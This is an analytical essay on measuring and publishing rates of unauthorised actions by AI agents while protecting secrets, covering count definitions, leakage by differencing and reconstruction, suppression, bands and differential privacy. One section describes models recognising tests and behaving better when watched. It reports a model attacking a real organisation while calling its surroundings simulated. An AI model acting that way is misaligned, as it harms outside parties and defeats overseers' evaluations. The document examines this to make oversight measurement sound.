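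The agency should write down its definition before anyone sees the results. It might read: "An unauthorised action is a completed action that the agent's written permissions did not allow, whether or not it caused harm. Repeated actions against the same target in one run count once. The rate covers all operational runs that began between 1 January and 31 December, excluding tests. Two reviewers from outside the programme classify each case."

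If an agent opens the same forbidden file 20 times in one run, a report could count one event or 20. Counting once per run shows how widespread the problem is, while counting every action shows how persistent the agents are. Either method can be reasonable, but switching between them would create a false trend.

"Harm" needs its own definition, because reviewers who know that the total looks high may be tempted to decide that a borderline case did no damage. The agency could list what qualifies, such as lost data, disclosure outside the programme or an interrupted service. It should also decide how to handle harm that emerges only months later.

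**The denominator.** The agency should divide by the activity that creates the risk and use the same denominator every year. Dividing by all runs makes sense if every run gives an agent a chance to exceed its permissions. But if only 90,000 of the 400,000 runs gave agents access to anything they could misuse, the rate for those runs would be 40 per 100,000 instead of 9. If the average run contained 50 steps, the agency could report 0.18 unauthorised actions per 100,000 steps.

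An event can be counted in the year it happened, the year someone discovered it or the year reviewers confirmed it. Using the date of the event gives the most meaningful rate, but the agency will sometimes have to revise old figures upwards. If it used the date of discovery, a thorough search of old logs would make the current year look dangerous.

**The labeller.** The person who decides which cases count should not be responsible for the programme's results. If monitoring software does the labelling, the agency should name the version, since a more sensitive monitor will find more events even if the agents haven't changed. Reviewers also need to check some of the runs labelled as clean, as the Justice Department's lawyers do with searches labelled as not concerning Americans. This is harder when events are rare. If reviewers checked 3,000 clean runs at random and found no missed events,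 there could still be about 400 runs with missed events among the 400,000. The agency would do better to concentrate on runs where an agent had access to sensitive systems or behaved unusually.

A count can miss events that fit its written definition if the software doesn't log them. The FBI had a definition of a query that covered its filter, but the software didn't record what the filter did. The same could happen with AI agents that start other agents to do part of their work. If the agency's system logs only the original agent's actions, the count will miss unauthorised actions by the agents it started. Before the year begins, the agency should list every way an agent can act and check that each one leaves a record. It should also have someone watch the system in use, which is how the government's lawyers have caught such problems.

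When the agency discovers a gap, it should state the exclusion beside the figure. The FBI could have written, "This total excludes searches made through the participants filter before early 2025. We can't estimate how many there were." A secret programme may need vaguer wording, but the agency can usually say that the figure excludes some activity without naming that activity.

The agency will eventually need to improve its definition, and a ban on changes would lock in its early mistakes. Each time it changes the definition, it should recalculate earlier years and publish the old and new figures together for at least one year, as ODNI did with the FBI's queries. It can do this only if it keeps detailed records as well as totals. If those records no longer exist, it should mark a break in the series and not claim a trend across it.

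### Why test results may not match real use

The specimen definition excludes tests because mixing them with real work can make the rate meaningless. If the agency added 100,000 easy test runs in which nothing went wrong, its rate would fall from 9 to 7.2 per 100,000 without any change in the agents' real work. Adding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour would probably raise it. The agency should report test results separately, with their own denominator.

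Even a separate test figure may not reflect how a model behaves in real use, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Clues might include invented company names, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave or a system with no other users. If the model behaves better when developers seem to be watching, its test results will look safer than its record in deployment.

Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised action in 200 of every 100,000 runs when it treats the task as real, but in 20 when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 56 per 100,000 (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200), although the rate in real use is 200. A newer model that behaves the same way but detects 95% of tests will have a measured rate of 29. The publisher could then announce that it had nearly halved the rate of unauthorised attempts, when the new model was only better at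 detecting tests.

A test score could also overstate how often a model would knowingly attack someone, because a model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may do things it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real. Claude Mythos 5 may have done this in 2026, when it attacked a real organisation while describing its surroundings as simulated. We can't know from that one case whether the model would have stopped if it had understood the situation.

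The incident also shows that a publisher should not rely on the model's opinion to classify an event as a test or a real incident. A sensible rule would classify the event by what the agent's actions reached, so that an attack on an outside organisation always counts as a real incident.

Models may recognise that they are being tested. A publisher can reduce this problem by building tests from real tasks and reporting how often the model appeared to recognise them. Comparing results from recognised and unrecognised tests also helps, but the two groups may differ in other ways, since the most artificial tests are often the easiest to spot. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The publisher needs a count from real use to support a claim about what agents do there.

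## Checking what a total gives away, and coarsening it

Once the agency has settled its definition, it has to work out what readers could learn from the finished count. Even published without the name of any programme, a total of 36 unauthorised actions in 400,000 runs could give away secret information, because readers will compare it with the agency's earlier figures and with everything else they know.

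### How totals leak

Small numbers in a detailed table are the easiest to exploit. Suppose the agency breaks its 36 actions down by month and type, and the table shows one deletion of an outside organisation's files in March. A foreign ministry that lost files in March may suspect that an American AI agent deleted them, and that the agency knows. A zero can be informative too. If the table shows no deletions that month, the ministry learns that the agency had nothing to do with the loss, missed it or authorised it.

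Differencing works whenever two totals overlap, and a publisher can create the overlap by restating old figures to make them comparable with new ones. Suppose the agency transfers one programme to another department, then restates last year's figures without it. It had published 36 events in 400,000 runs, and now publishes 22 in 365,000. Subtraction gives 14 events in 35,000 runs for the missing programme, a rate of 40 per 100,000 against 6 for the others. Publishing rates instead of counts would not prevent this, because anyone who knows the two run totals can multiply them by the rates, 9.0 and 6.0 per 100,000, to get 36 and 21.9 events.

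A change of definition creates the same risk. Publishing the old and new figures side by side lets readers tell a real change from one caused by the new definition. But if the new definition drops a type of event that occurs in only one programme, the difference between the figures is that programme's count of those events. Before releasing two overlapping totals, the agency should ask whether it would be willing to publish the difference.

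A sudden change in a total can reveal a single operation. The NSA usually hides the names of American people and companies in its intelligence reports, and other agencies can ask it to "unmask" them. According to ODNI, the NSA unmasked 12,873 identities from Section 702 reports in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025, and the increase came from one report about foreign hackers targeting critical infrastructure. If everything else stayed level, that report accounted for roughly 11,600 identities. Even if ODNI hadn't explained the increase, hackers who had attacked American infrastructure in 2025 might have guessed from it that the NSA had noticed them.

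Readers can also draw a harmless inference from the same surveillance figures with simple arithmetic. The FBI receives Section 702 data only on foreign targets relevant to its open national security investigations. ODNI reports the FBI's share as about 3.67% of 291,824 targets in 2024 and 3.02% of 349,823 in 2025, or roughly 10,710 and 10,565 targets. The FBI's number hardly changed while the total rose by a fifth, so almost all the growth was in targets whose data the FBI did not receive.

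In April 2025 the surveillance court approved a new category of collection, on international drug trafficking, which only the CIA and NSA may use. An analyst who combines this public fact with the total might go further and guess that drug targets explain much of the growth. The figures don't prove it, since the total has risen almost every year, but the guess is better than anyone could make from the total alone. This is an example of the mosaic effect, produced by facts that the government released deliberately.

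### Rebuilding the records

A large enough set of statistics can reveal nearly every record behind it. Suppose the agency published a web page giving the exact number of unauthorised actions in any period a user chose. A user could ask about the first half of the year, then keep halving every period that contained an event. About 500 searches would identify all 36 runs among the 400,000, assuming that no two started at the same moment.

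Small errors in the answers do not prevent this kind of attack. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database of n records, each containing a 0 or a 1. An attacker can ask for the total over any group of records, and the publisher answers with a small error. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover almost all the records in a feasible computing time by asking for the totals of on the order of n(log n)² randomly chosen groups.

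The attacker searches for a list of 0s and 1s that fits every answer, allowing for the errors. If a candidate list is wrong in k places, its total for a random group will typically be off by on the order of √k, because the mistakes only partly cancel out. When k is a sizeable share of n, this gap is larger than the errors, so at least one of the many answers will rule the list out. Any list that fits every answer must therefore be nearly right. For 400,000 records, √n is about 632, so errors large enough to stop an attacker with unlimited questions would be far larger than a count of 36, and the agency's best protection is to answer few questions.

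The US Census Bureau tested the danger on its own tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild each person's block (the smallest census area), sex, age, race and ethnicity using 34 of the 180 sets of 2010 census tables. One block in South Dakota had a single resident. One table gave the person's race, another the sex and age group, and a third the ethnicity, so together they gave a full record that no single table contained. For a block of 16 people in Alabama, software found that only one set of 16 records fitted all the tables.

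The same was true of 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, with ages sorted into 38 groups. An attacker could confirm this without any secret data. The team then simulated an attacker who also had a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages. In the blocks with only one solution, this attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, with 95% accuracy. The bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables, but this evidently did not do enough to prevent such an attack.

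Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier version of the bureau's claims, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so finding one proves little. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how far any two solutions for a block could differ. The difference was zero for the 97 million people, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Across the whole country, up to 20.1% of records could differ, so the objection still partly holds for the rest of the population.

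Leaving out two of the 34 tables, both about race, reduced the number of people whose records could be reconstructed with certainty from 97.2 million to 82.9 million. A publisher that approves tables one at a time could easily miss this, because neither table looks dangerous alone. The invented agency would publish far fewer figures than the 150 billion in the 2010 census, so a few yearly totals would not expose its individual runs. The realistic danger is that someone will isolate a programme by subtracting one total from another.

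### The Pentagon's weapons reports

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's weapons testing office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. Congress created the office, known as DOT&E, in 1983 to check before mass production whether weapons work. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now officially need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

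The Pentagon cited the mosaic effect as its justification, saying that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine "disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official gave Federal News Network the same reason.

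The worry is reasonable in principle, because AI can read 25 years of reports in minutes and trace one faulty component through every weapon that uses it. However, the statements quoted in these articles include no example of a vulnerability that someone could find this way. Removing the reports also protected little, since they had been public for years and any foreign intelligence service that wanted them could already have copied them. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the Pentagon's website on 17 August. POGO then posted links to them and its own copies. Withholding future reports might protect something, but the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether those would be public.

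Critics also think the removal was illegal. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out that the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its report with no restrictions on sharing (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). POGO cites a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

Another objection is that the Pentagon wanted to hide embarrassing results. It had cut DOT&E's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30 the year before. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon also blocked an entire congressional watchdog report on the F-35 fighter as "controlled unclassified information", the first time this had happened to any of the watchdog's acquisition reviews in two decades of yearly F-35 reports. Breaking Defense reports that Warren made a similar complaint under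 the previous administration, when DOT&E moved many performance details into a restricted version.

The most revealing evidence about motive dates from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon also kept these reports off its website. Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". A failed test is useful to an enemy and embarrassing to the Pentagon for the same reason, so an official can sincerely cite security while also benefiting from the secrecy. The Pentagon removed the reports on good weapons along with the rest, so Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, went too far when he told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the reports is "proof positive" that the weapons are bad.

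### Simple ways to coarsen a figure

Rounding is the simplest remedy, but it often protects less than it seems. If the agency rounds 36 to 40 and the legislative committee rounds its 22 to 20, readers can work out that the missing programme had between 11 and 29 events, still far above the average of three. Rounding both to the nearest 50 widens the range to between 1 and 74, but the published figures would then be 50 and 0, and the public would learn very little from them.

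The agency must also round every number connected to the figure. If it prints 40 events beside a rate of 9.0 per 100,000 and a total of 400,000 runs, a reader can calculate the exact count of 36. If the agency updates a running total after every event, readers also know that the count is exactly 35 when the rounded figure changes from 30 to 40.

Many statistical offices set a **minimum cell size** for tables and hide any smaller number. Suppose the agency sorts its programmes into three groups and sets the minimum at 5.

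| Programmes | Reading forbidden data | Changing or deleting data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cyber defence | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Logistics | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Hiding only the 2 and the 3 does not protect them, because a reader can subtract 8 from 10 and 5 from 8. The agency has to hide the 8 and the 5 as well, which statisticians call **secondary suppression**. A reader can then work out only that each of the two small counts is between 0 and 5. Protecting these two counts means hiding four of the six detailed numbers.

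**Merging categories** loses less information here. Combining analysis with logistics gives 13 events of reading forbidden data and 5 of changing or deleting it, so every cell meets the minimum and the agency can print them all. The public gets a complete table but can no longer compare analysis with logistics.

Neither method fixes the cyber defence row, which looks safe because its numbers are large. One programme accounts for 14 of its 18 events. If the group contains only two programmes, the manager of the other one can subtract their own 4 from the total and learn the first programme's count. The agency therefore needs a minimum number of programmes in each group as well as a minimum number of events, and it should avoid groups in which one programme accounts for most of the events.

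**Delay** protects a secret that loses its value with time. A count of last year's runs is much less useful to an enemy than this week's. But a publisher can insist on secrecy long after the danger has passed. In 2018 the Pentagon deleted troop numbers for Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan from a quarterly report, including figures about three months old. Representative Jackie Speier told the defence secretary that hiding such old numbers gave "no combat advantage", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Growing Pentagon Secrecy* (2018). Her argument is persuasive if troop levels change quickly, but less so if an old number is still roughly right. Delay does not protect a lasting secret, such as a programme's existence.

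### Bands and *Twitter v. Garland*

For more than a decade, American technology companies have used bands to report how many secret demands for users' data they receive from the government. Some demands come with orders from the surveillance court, and others are "national security letters", which the FBI can issue without a judge. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let companies publish these counts, but only in bands. Congress wrote a version of the scheme into law in 2015.

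The law lets companies report in narrower bands if they publish less detail. A company that separates its demands into several types must use bands of 1,000, starting with 0 to 999. If it uses fewer types, it can use bands of 500. If it combines all demands into one total, it can use bands of 250 for a six-month period. It can use bands of 100 for a combined yearly total, but only if it waits at least a year after the end of that year to publish. A company must leave demands about a new service out of its detailed counts of court orders for 540 days, presumably so that a jump in the counts does not reveal when the government began watching that service.

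Twitter wanted to publish more precise numbers and sent the FBI a draft report in April 2014. The FBI considered some of the information classified, and Twitter sued that October on free speech grounds. In March 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland*. The judges accepted that the restriction needed a very strong justification because it targeted the content of Twitter's speech, but they found one in classified statements from the FBI. They reasoned that precise numbers would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching and how its surveillance was changing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

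The court also refused to let Twitter's lawyers see the classified evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether somewhat narrower bands would have done any harm. The government's argument is strongest for figures on individual companies, since a suspect can switch to a service that receives fewer demands. It is much weaker for national totals, which ODNI publishes without bands. The invented agency could likewise publish an exact total and keep the count for each programme secret.

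Wide bands make a figure nearly useless to a small company's users. Companies with 3 and 450 demands would both report 0 to 499, and because that band includes zero, users couldn't tell whether either company had received any. If a company's count doubled from 240 to 480, its published figure would stay the same.

### How a publisher could abuse these methods

Each way of protecting a secret also gives a dishonest publisher a way to hide bad results. Suppose an agency had 20 events last year and 36 this year. Bands of 25 would show an increase, from 0–24 to 25–49. Bands of 50 would show 0–49 in both years. If the agency chose its bands after seeing the counts, it could use bands of 50 to hide the increase without publishing a false figure.

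It can avoid this by fixing the bands in advance and making each one twice as wide as the last: 10–19, 20–39, 40–79 and so on. Any count of 10 or more that doubles must then move into the next band. These bands would also protect the secret programme quite well, since 36 and 22 both fall in 20–39. A reader who compared the two would learn only that the programme had between 0 and 19 events. The main drawback is that a rise from 39 to 40 looks like a rise from 20 to 79.

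An agency could use a minimum cell size to hide bad results by choosing its categories to suit. If it split its 12 cases of changing or deleting data into four types with 3 cases each, every count would fall below the minimum of 5, and the agency could withhold them all. It could also obscure a bad category by merging it with a much larger good one. The agency should fix its categories before the year begins, and a cleared reviewer should compare the published table with the exact one.

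The mosaic effect is the easiest excuse to abuse for withholding a figure, because almost any fact could contribute to some inference. The US ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment is hard to enforce when the reason for secrecy is secret. A better rule would require an official who withholds a figure on these grounds to write down which secret is at risk, which public facts someone would combine to find it, and what the new figure adds. The explanation could be classified, as long as an independent cleared reviewer reads it. The reviewer should also ask whether the official would have withheld the figure if it had been low. If a count of 3 would have been safe to publish, the official needs to explain why a count of 36 is not.

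### Checking a planned release

The agency can check its figures with the following routine before each release:

1. Write down the secrets as precise statements, such as "one programme had 14 of the 36 events". A vague aim like "protect operations" gives nobody anything to test.
2. Collect every related figure that is already public, including old reports, corrections, committee statements, budgets, court filings, job advertisements and press leaks. Add what particular readers know privately, such as a programme manager's own count.
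3. Write each figure as an equation or a range, and have software calculate the smallest and largest value that each secret number could take. If the two are equal, the number has leaked. The Census Bureau's team used much the same method on its blocks.
4. Give the public material to analysts who don't know the secrets, and let them use AI tools. Have one group work with the new figure and another without it. If both groups guess a secret equally well, withholding the figure would not protect it.
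5. If something leaks, try the smallest change that fixes it, such as merging two categories, and repeat the calculation. Keep a record of everything released, because next year's figures will have to pass the same check against this year's.

The agency should set its standard before running the calculation. It might require that no reader can rule out an ordinary count of three for any programme. Rounding to the nearest ten would fail this test once the committee had published its figure.

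This routine covers only what is public on the day of the check. A remark by a committee member next year could supply the number someone needs to work out a secret figure by subtraction, and the agency can't take back a total that people have already copied. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its limit on what a result can reveal holds whatever other facts come out later.

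## Adding noise with differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It adds random noise to a figure to protect one unit at a time, so the publisher has to choose whether that unit is a task run, a person or a whole programme. Whether the method works for the invented agency depends largely on that choice.

### The definition

Imagine two versions of the agency's records, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular run. A publishing method M is differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results:

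Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, any result that could come from the records with the run must be nearly as likely to come from the records without it. Epsilon (ε) sets how much the two probabilities can differ, which is about 11% when ε is 0.1 and a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a common, looser version that adds a tiny number called delta to the right-hand side, so that the limit can fail in very rare cases.

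### How much noise to add

The agency first calculates the sensitivity of its figure, which is the most that adding or removing one protected unit could change it. If each run adds either 0 or 1 to the total, the sensitivity is 1.

The agency then draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The spread of the noise, called its scale, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/scale). With an epsilon of 1, the scale is also 1 and the noise stays within about 3 events 95% of the time, so the agency would usually publish a number between 33 and 39.

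To see why this satisfies the definition, suppose the true count is 36, or 35 without one of the runs, and the agency publishes 38. The noise would have to be 2 with that run included and 3 without it. Laplace noise of 2 is e times as likely as noise of 3, which is the largest ratio that an epsilon of 1 allows. For any other published number, the ratio is still at most e, because removing one run never changes the required noise by more than 1.

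The table below assumes a foreign analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular run contained an unauthorised action. The last two columns show what different values of epsilon would mean for that analyst and for the accuracy of the agency's count.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio of probabilities | Highest the analyst's 50% can rise | Size of the noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
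| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | within 30 events |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | within 3 events |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | within 0.6 of an event |

An epsilon of 1 barely reduces the precision of the published figure here. The agency's count of 36 already has a standard deviation of 6 from chance alone, and the noise raises that only to about 6.2. With the whole-number version of Laplace noise that Liu and colleagues use, the published figure would be exactly 36 nearly half the time, although readers couldn't tell when it matched the agency's count.

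Noise distorts detailed tables more, because every cell needs its own. A cell with 2 events might come out as 5 or −1. The agency can replace negative numbers with zero without weakening the privacy protection, as with any change it makes to a noisy result without looking at the records again. But if it does this often, its small counts will be too high on average.

### Repeated releases

Each release about the same unit weakens its protection, and the epsilons add up. If the agency answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the total epsilon would be 100, and a reader could average the answers to recover the true figure of 36 almost exactly. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) mentions two defences: refusing further questions, or deriving the noise from the question so that the same question always gets the same answer.

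Epsilons don't add up in this way when releases cover separate units. If the agency published 12 monthly counts with an epsilon of 1 each, every run would appear in only one count, so its epsilon would still be 1. A programme that operated all year would appear in all 12, so its total would be 12. The agency should therefore set a total budget for each protected unit over several years and decide in advance which figures to use it on.

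### Protecting a whole programme

Noise that protects single runs does not hide the agency's real secret, which is that one programme accounts for 14 of the 36 events. Suppose the agency publishes 37. A reader who knows the legislative committee's figure of 22, which omits that programme, can subtract it to get 15 and conclude that the programme probably had between 12 and 18 events. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only one run at a time. For 14 events together the epsilon is 14, which allows a published figure to be up to about 1.2 million times as likely with those events as without them.

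To protect the programme, the agency must make a whole programme the protected unit. The count's sensitivity then has no obvious limit, since a programme could have any number of events. The agency has to cap the number of events it counts from any programme, say at 10. It must choose the cap without looking at the data, or the cap could reveal something about them.

With an epsilon of 1, the noise now has a scale of 10 and stays within about 30 events 95% of the time. The cap also cuts the worst programme's count from 14 events to 10, which lowers the total to 32 before the agency adds any noise. The published figure would usually fall between 2 and 62, and about one time in fifty it would be negative. The public would learn more from the doubling bands described earlier, which would place the count between 20 and 39, though the bands carry no mathematical guarantee.

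A different cap doesn't solve the problem. A cap of 14 would keep all 36 events but widen the noise to about 42 either way. A cap of 5 would halve the noise to 15 but count only 5 of the worst programme's events. Any cap also hides the result that the public may most need to know, because the capped total would not change if that programme had 140 unauthorised actions next year.

The denominator is even harder to protect. Programmes average about 33,000 runs, so the agency might cap each at 40,000. The noise would then stay within about 120,000 runs, on a true total of 400,000. Publishing both the numerator and denominator at this strength would bring the combined epsilon to 2.

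The noise is large relative to the count because the agency has only 12 programmes. If it ran 1,200 similar programmes with 3,600 events, the same noise of about 30 would be less than 1% of the count. Differential privacy therefore suits secrets about individuals in a large group far better than secrets about a few large programmes.

A single NSA report caused the 2025 surge in unmasked identities, to 24,487, which shows how one record can dominate a total. ODNI gives the same explanation for a surge in 2023, when the NSA unmasked 31,330 identities. Noise that protected one identity would stay within about 3, so the jump would remain obvious. Hiding a report that accounted for roughly 11,600 identities would require noise with a scale of 11,600, which could easily exceed the whole total.

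The NSA could instead cap each report at 50 identities. It issued 2,423 reports with masked identities in 2025. Apart from the large one, they averaged about five unmaskings each, so most would probably stay under the cap. The noise would stay within about 150, but the 2025 total would be about 12,900 and would no longer show the surge. That might fairly represent the NSA's ordinary practice, but it would leave out nearly half of the identities the agency unmasked. ODNI published the exact number with an explanation, which was more useful to the public.

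### Facts about the whole dataset

The standard definition of differential privacy is designed to allow accurate reporting of facts about the whole dataset, since publishers usually want to report those. If the agency protected single runs, it could still publish its total of 400,000 runs to within about 3. Some versions of the definition compare two datasets of equal size, with one record replaced, and these don't protect the size at all. But a secret agency may need to hide the size, because a sudden rise in runs can show that it has opened a new site.

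In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) try to extend the protection to such facts. They give the example of a hospital that wants to hide its mortality rate, where ordinary differential privacy would hide only whether a particular patient was in the data. They offer definitions for secrets that are properties of the dataset itself and for secrets that are properties of the wider population the data came from.

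In a framework called Pufferfish, the publisher specifies exactly what to hide. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes a secret as a statement, such as "Bob has cancer", that is true or false of the data. The publisher lists pairs of statements that an attacker must not be able to tell apart. An agency's pair might be "a new programme opened this year" and "the existing programmes grew". The publisher also lists the ways in which the data could plausibly have arisen. For each of these, the published result must be nearly equally likely whichever statement in a pair is true.

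Because the publisher needs to hide only the listed secrets, it can often add less noise. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies the idea to advertising, where the secret is the share of an audience that has a sensitive trait.

In 2023 Zinan Lin and colleagues proposed another approach, summary statistic privacy. It measures the highest chance that an attacker could guess a secret statistic to within a chosen margin. One of their methods sorts the possible values of the secret into bins and releases the same output for every value in a bin, much as publishing a band instead of an exact figure does.

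These methods fit the agency's problem better than the standard definition, but they depend on assumptions that the agency can't easily check. A Pufferfish guarantee no longer applies if a foreign analyst knows something that fits none of the listed possibilities. Under the standard definition, the epsilons of repeated releases add up to a limit on the total privacy loss, but Pufferfish guarantees don't always combine this way. The agency might hide how many programmes it has while publishing its incident rate, but no method can hide a fact that the public figure is meant to report.

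### The census and the choice of epsilon

The largest public test of differential privacy was the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau adopted it after finding that its older methods left people exposed to reconstruction attacks. The bureau published each state's total population exactly and added noise to the counts for smaller areas. For the tables used to draw voting districts, it chose a total epsilon of about 19.6. An epsilon that large allows an enormous ratio between the two probabilities, but the bureau divided it among a very large number of statistics, so each received a good deal of noise.

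Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that the method was illegal because it made the data inaccurate. That June, a federal court refused to block the release, and the state dropped the case a few months later. In September 2025, Republican youth groups in Florida filed a new federal lawsuit challenging the noise and one of the bureau's methods for estimating missing residents.

Part of the inaccuracy came from adjustments the bureau made after adding the noise, so that no count was negative and the tables agreed with each other. These adjustments tended to raise small counts and lower large ones. Researchers asked for the unadjusted noisy counts, whose errors average out to zero, and the bureau released those for the redistricting data in 2023. The invented agency could avoid the same complaint by publishing its unadjusted noisy count, even if it is negative, beside any adjusted version.

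The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published its final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy in March 2025. NIST says epsilon has to be judged together with the protected unit, because an epsilon of 1 for a run and an epsilon of 1 for a programme are very different guarantees. It also tells evaluators to check whether the software adds the noise correctly and how well the publisher guards the raw records. Saying only "we used differential privacy" tells readers little about how strong the protection is, so a publisher should state the epsilon, the protected unit, any cap, and how much of the privacy budget earlier releases have used.

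### Summaries of private conversations

The method is more promising for AI developers, because they have many users and each contributes little to the total. Suppose a developer finds that 2,000 of a million conversations broke a rule. If it makes each user the protected unit, counts at most five conversations per user and sets epsilon to 1, the noise will stay within about 15 conversations, or less than 1% of the 2,000.

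In practice, developers mostly rely on minimum group sizes. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a system for studying how people use Claude. The company renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. One language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar descriptions. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users. A second model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information. Anthropic tells users that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". OpenAI has used a simpler design. Models assign fixed labels to conversations, and the company publishes only results that combine at least 100 users.

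Figures from such a system also depend on which conversations go in. For the main results in the *Clio* paper (2024), Anthropic used a million conversations from one week in October 2024. It excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those whose data it does not retain. In some other analyses, it sampled Claude's individual replies, which gave long conversations more weight than short ones. A misuse rate calculated from these samples could differ between the two methods and would not cover business customers.

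*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an outsider could extract private medical details from a local copy of Clio, despite its minimum group sizes and automated privacy check. The conversations were invented, and the study did not attack Anthropic's live system. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described several defences it was exploring.

Meanwhile, in 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies with the system, giving them only the grouped results, never the conversations. A separate privacy audit of the pilot reported that its testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider everyone who might now have a reason to attack. The audit is useful evidence about the attacks its testers tried, but unlike differential privacy, it sets no limit on what a different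 attack could reveal.

Urania, from researchers at Google, is a differentially private system modelled on Clio. It groups conversations using a noisy method, adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small groups. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords. Because that model isn't given the conversations, its summary can't reveal more about them than the noisy keywords do.

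In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, nearly every detail that the attacker confidently extracted from the copy of Clio was correct. With Urania at an epsilon of 25, 15% to 51% were correct, depending on the language models used. At an epsilon of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Even 25 is a very weak privacy setting, so these results show that some noise helps, but not that Urania would be safe at that level.

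Stronger protection makes the summaries much less informative. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, unprotected version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The score fell from 0.72 at a total epsilon of about 17 to 0.08 at about 5, as the number of groups dropped from roughly 3,700 to 300. The researchers couldn't tell which topics were missing. Small groups are the most likely to fall below the threshold, which is a serious problem for safety work because the rarest behaviour may be the most important.

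Urania also protects each conversation rather than each user, so someone with 20 conversations could have a total epsilon 20 times as high. A developer that already knows what it wants to count would do better to publish a noisy count that protects each user, and reserve written summaries for discovering behaviour it had not thought to look for.

### Noise as an alibi

A dishonest publisher can subtract events from the true count and blame the noise. Suppose the agency protects whole programmes and publishes 17 when its capped total is 32. With noise of scale 10, an honest release would be at least 15 below the capped total about 11% of the time. It would be at least 15 below the true count of 36 about 17% of the time, because the cap has already removed 4 events. Outsiders who suspected cheating couldn't prove it. The agency couldn't clear itself by revealing the noise, because anyone could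 subtract it from the published figure and recover the secret total.

The agency could also cheat without inventing a number. If it drew the noise ten times and kept the lowest result, it would have about a 69% chance of getting a figure at least 15 too low. Each draw would come from the correct distribution, so an inspection of the software might find nothing wrong. The agency could also choose a very small epsilon after a bad year, so that the noise hid the increase, and claim it was protecting secrecy.

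Fixing epsilon and the cap before the year begins would stop the last trick. An auditor with access to the true totals could catch some of the others over time, since properly drawn noise should make the published figure too high about as often as too low. The chance of five releases in a row each being at least 15 too low is less than 1 in 50,000 if the noise is properly drawn. But five releases of an annual figure take five years, and a publisher that cheated only in its worst year would probably not be caught.

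### Proving that the noise was fair

Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, describe a way to prove that the noise was random without revealing it. The publisher and an outside checker create the noise together, so that neither controls it and only the publisher knows it. *VDDP* (2025) points out that an ordinary proof that the output is valid would not be enough, because a noisy method has many valid outputs and a publisher could pick the one it liked best.

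Their method starts with a commitment to each record, coded 1 if the run contained an unauthorised action and 0 if it did not. It then works as follows:

1. The publisher secretly chooses a long list of coins, each 0 or 1, and commits to them. It proves that every commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without showing which.
2. The publisher and the checker then generate an equally long list of public coins. For each coin, both choose a random number, commit to it and reveal it, and the sum of the two numbers determines the result. Neither can steer the outcome if the other chooses at random.
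3. Wherever the public coin is 1, the publisher flips its secret coin, turning 0 into 1 or 1 into 0. The number of 1s in the final list is the noise.
4. The publisher releases the true count plus the noise, along with a number that lets the checker test the total.
5. The checker makes the same flips to the commitments, which it can do without opening them, and combines them with the commitments to the records. The result matches the published total only if the publisher did the sum correctly.

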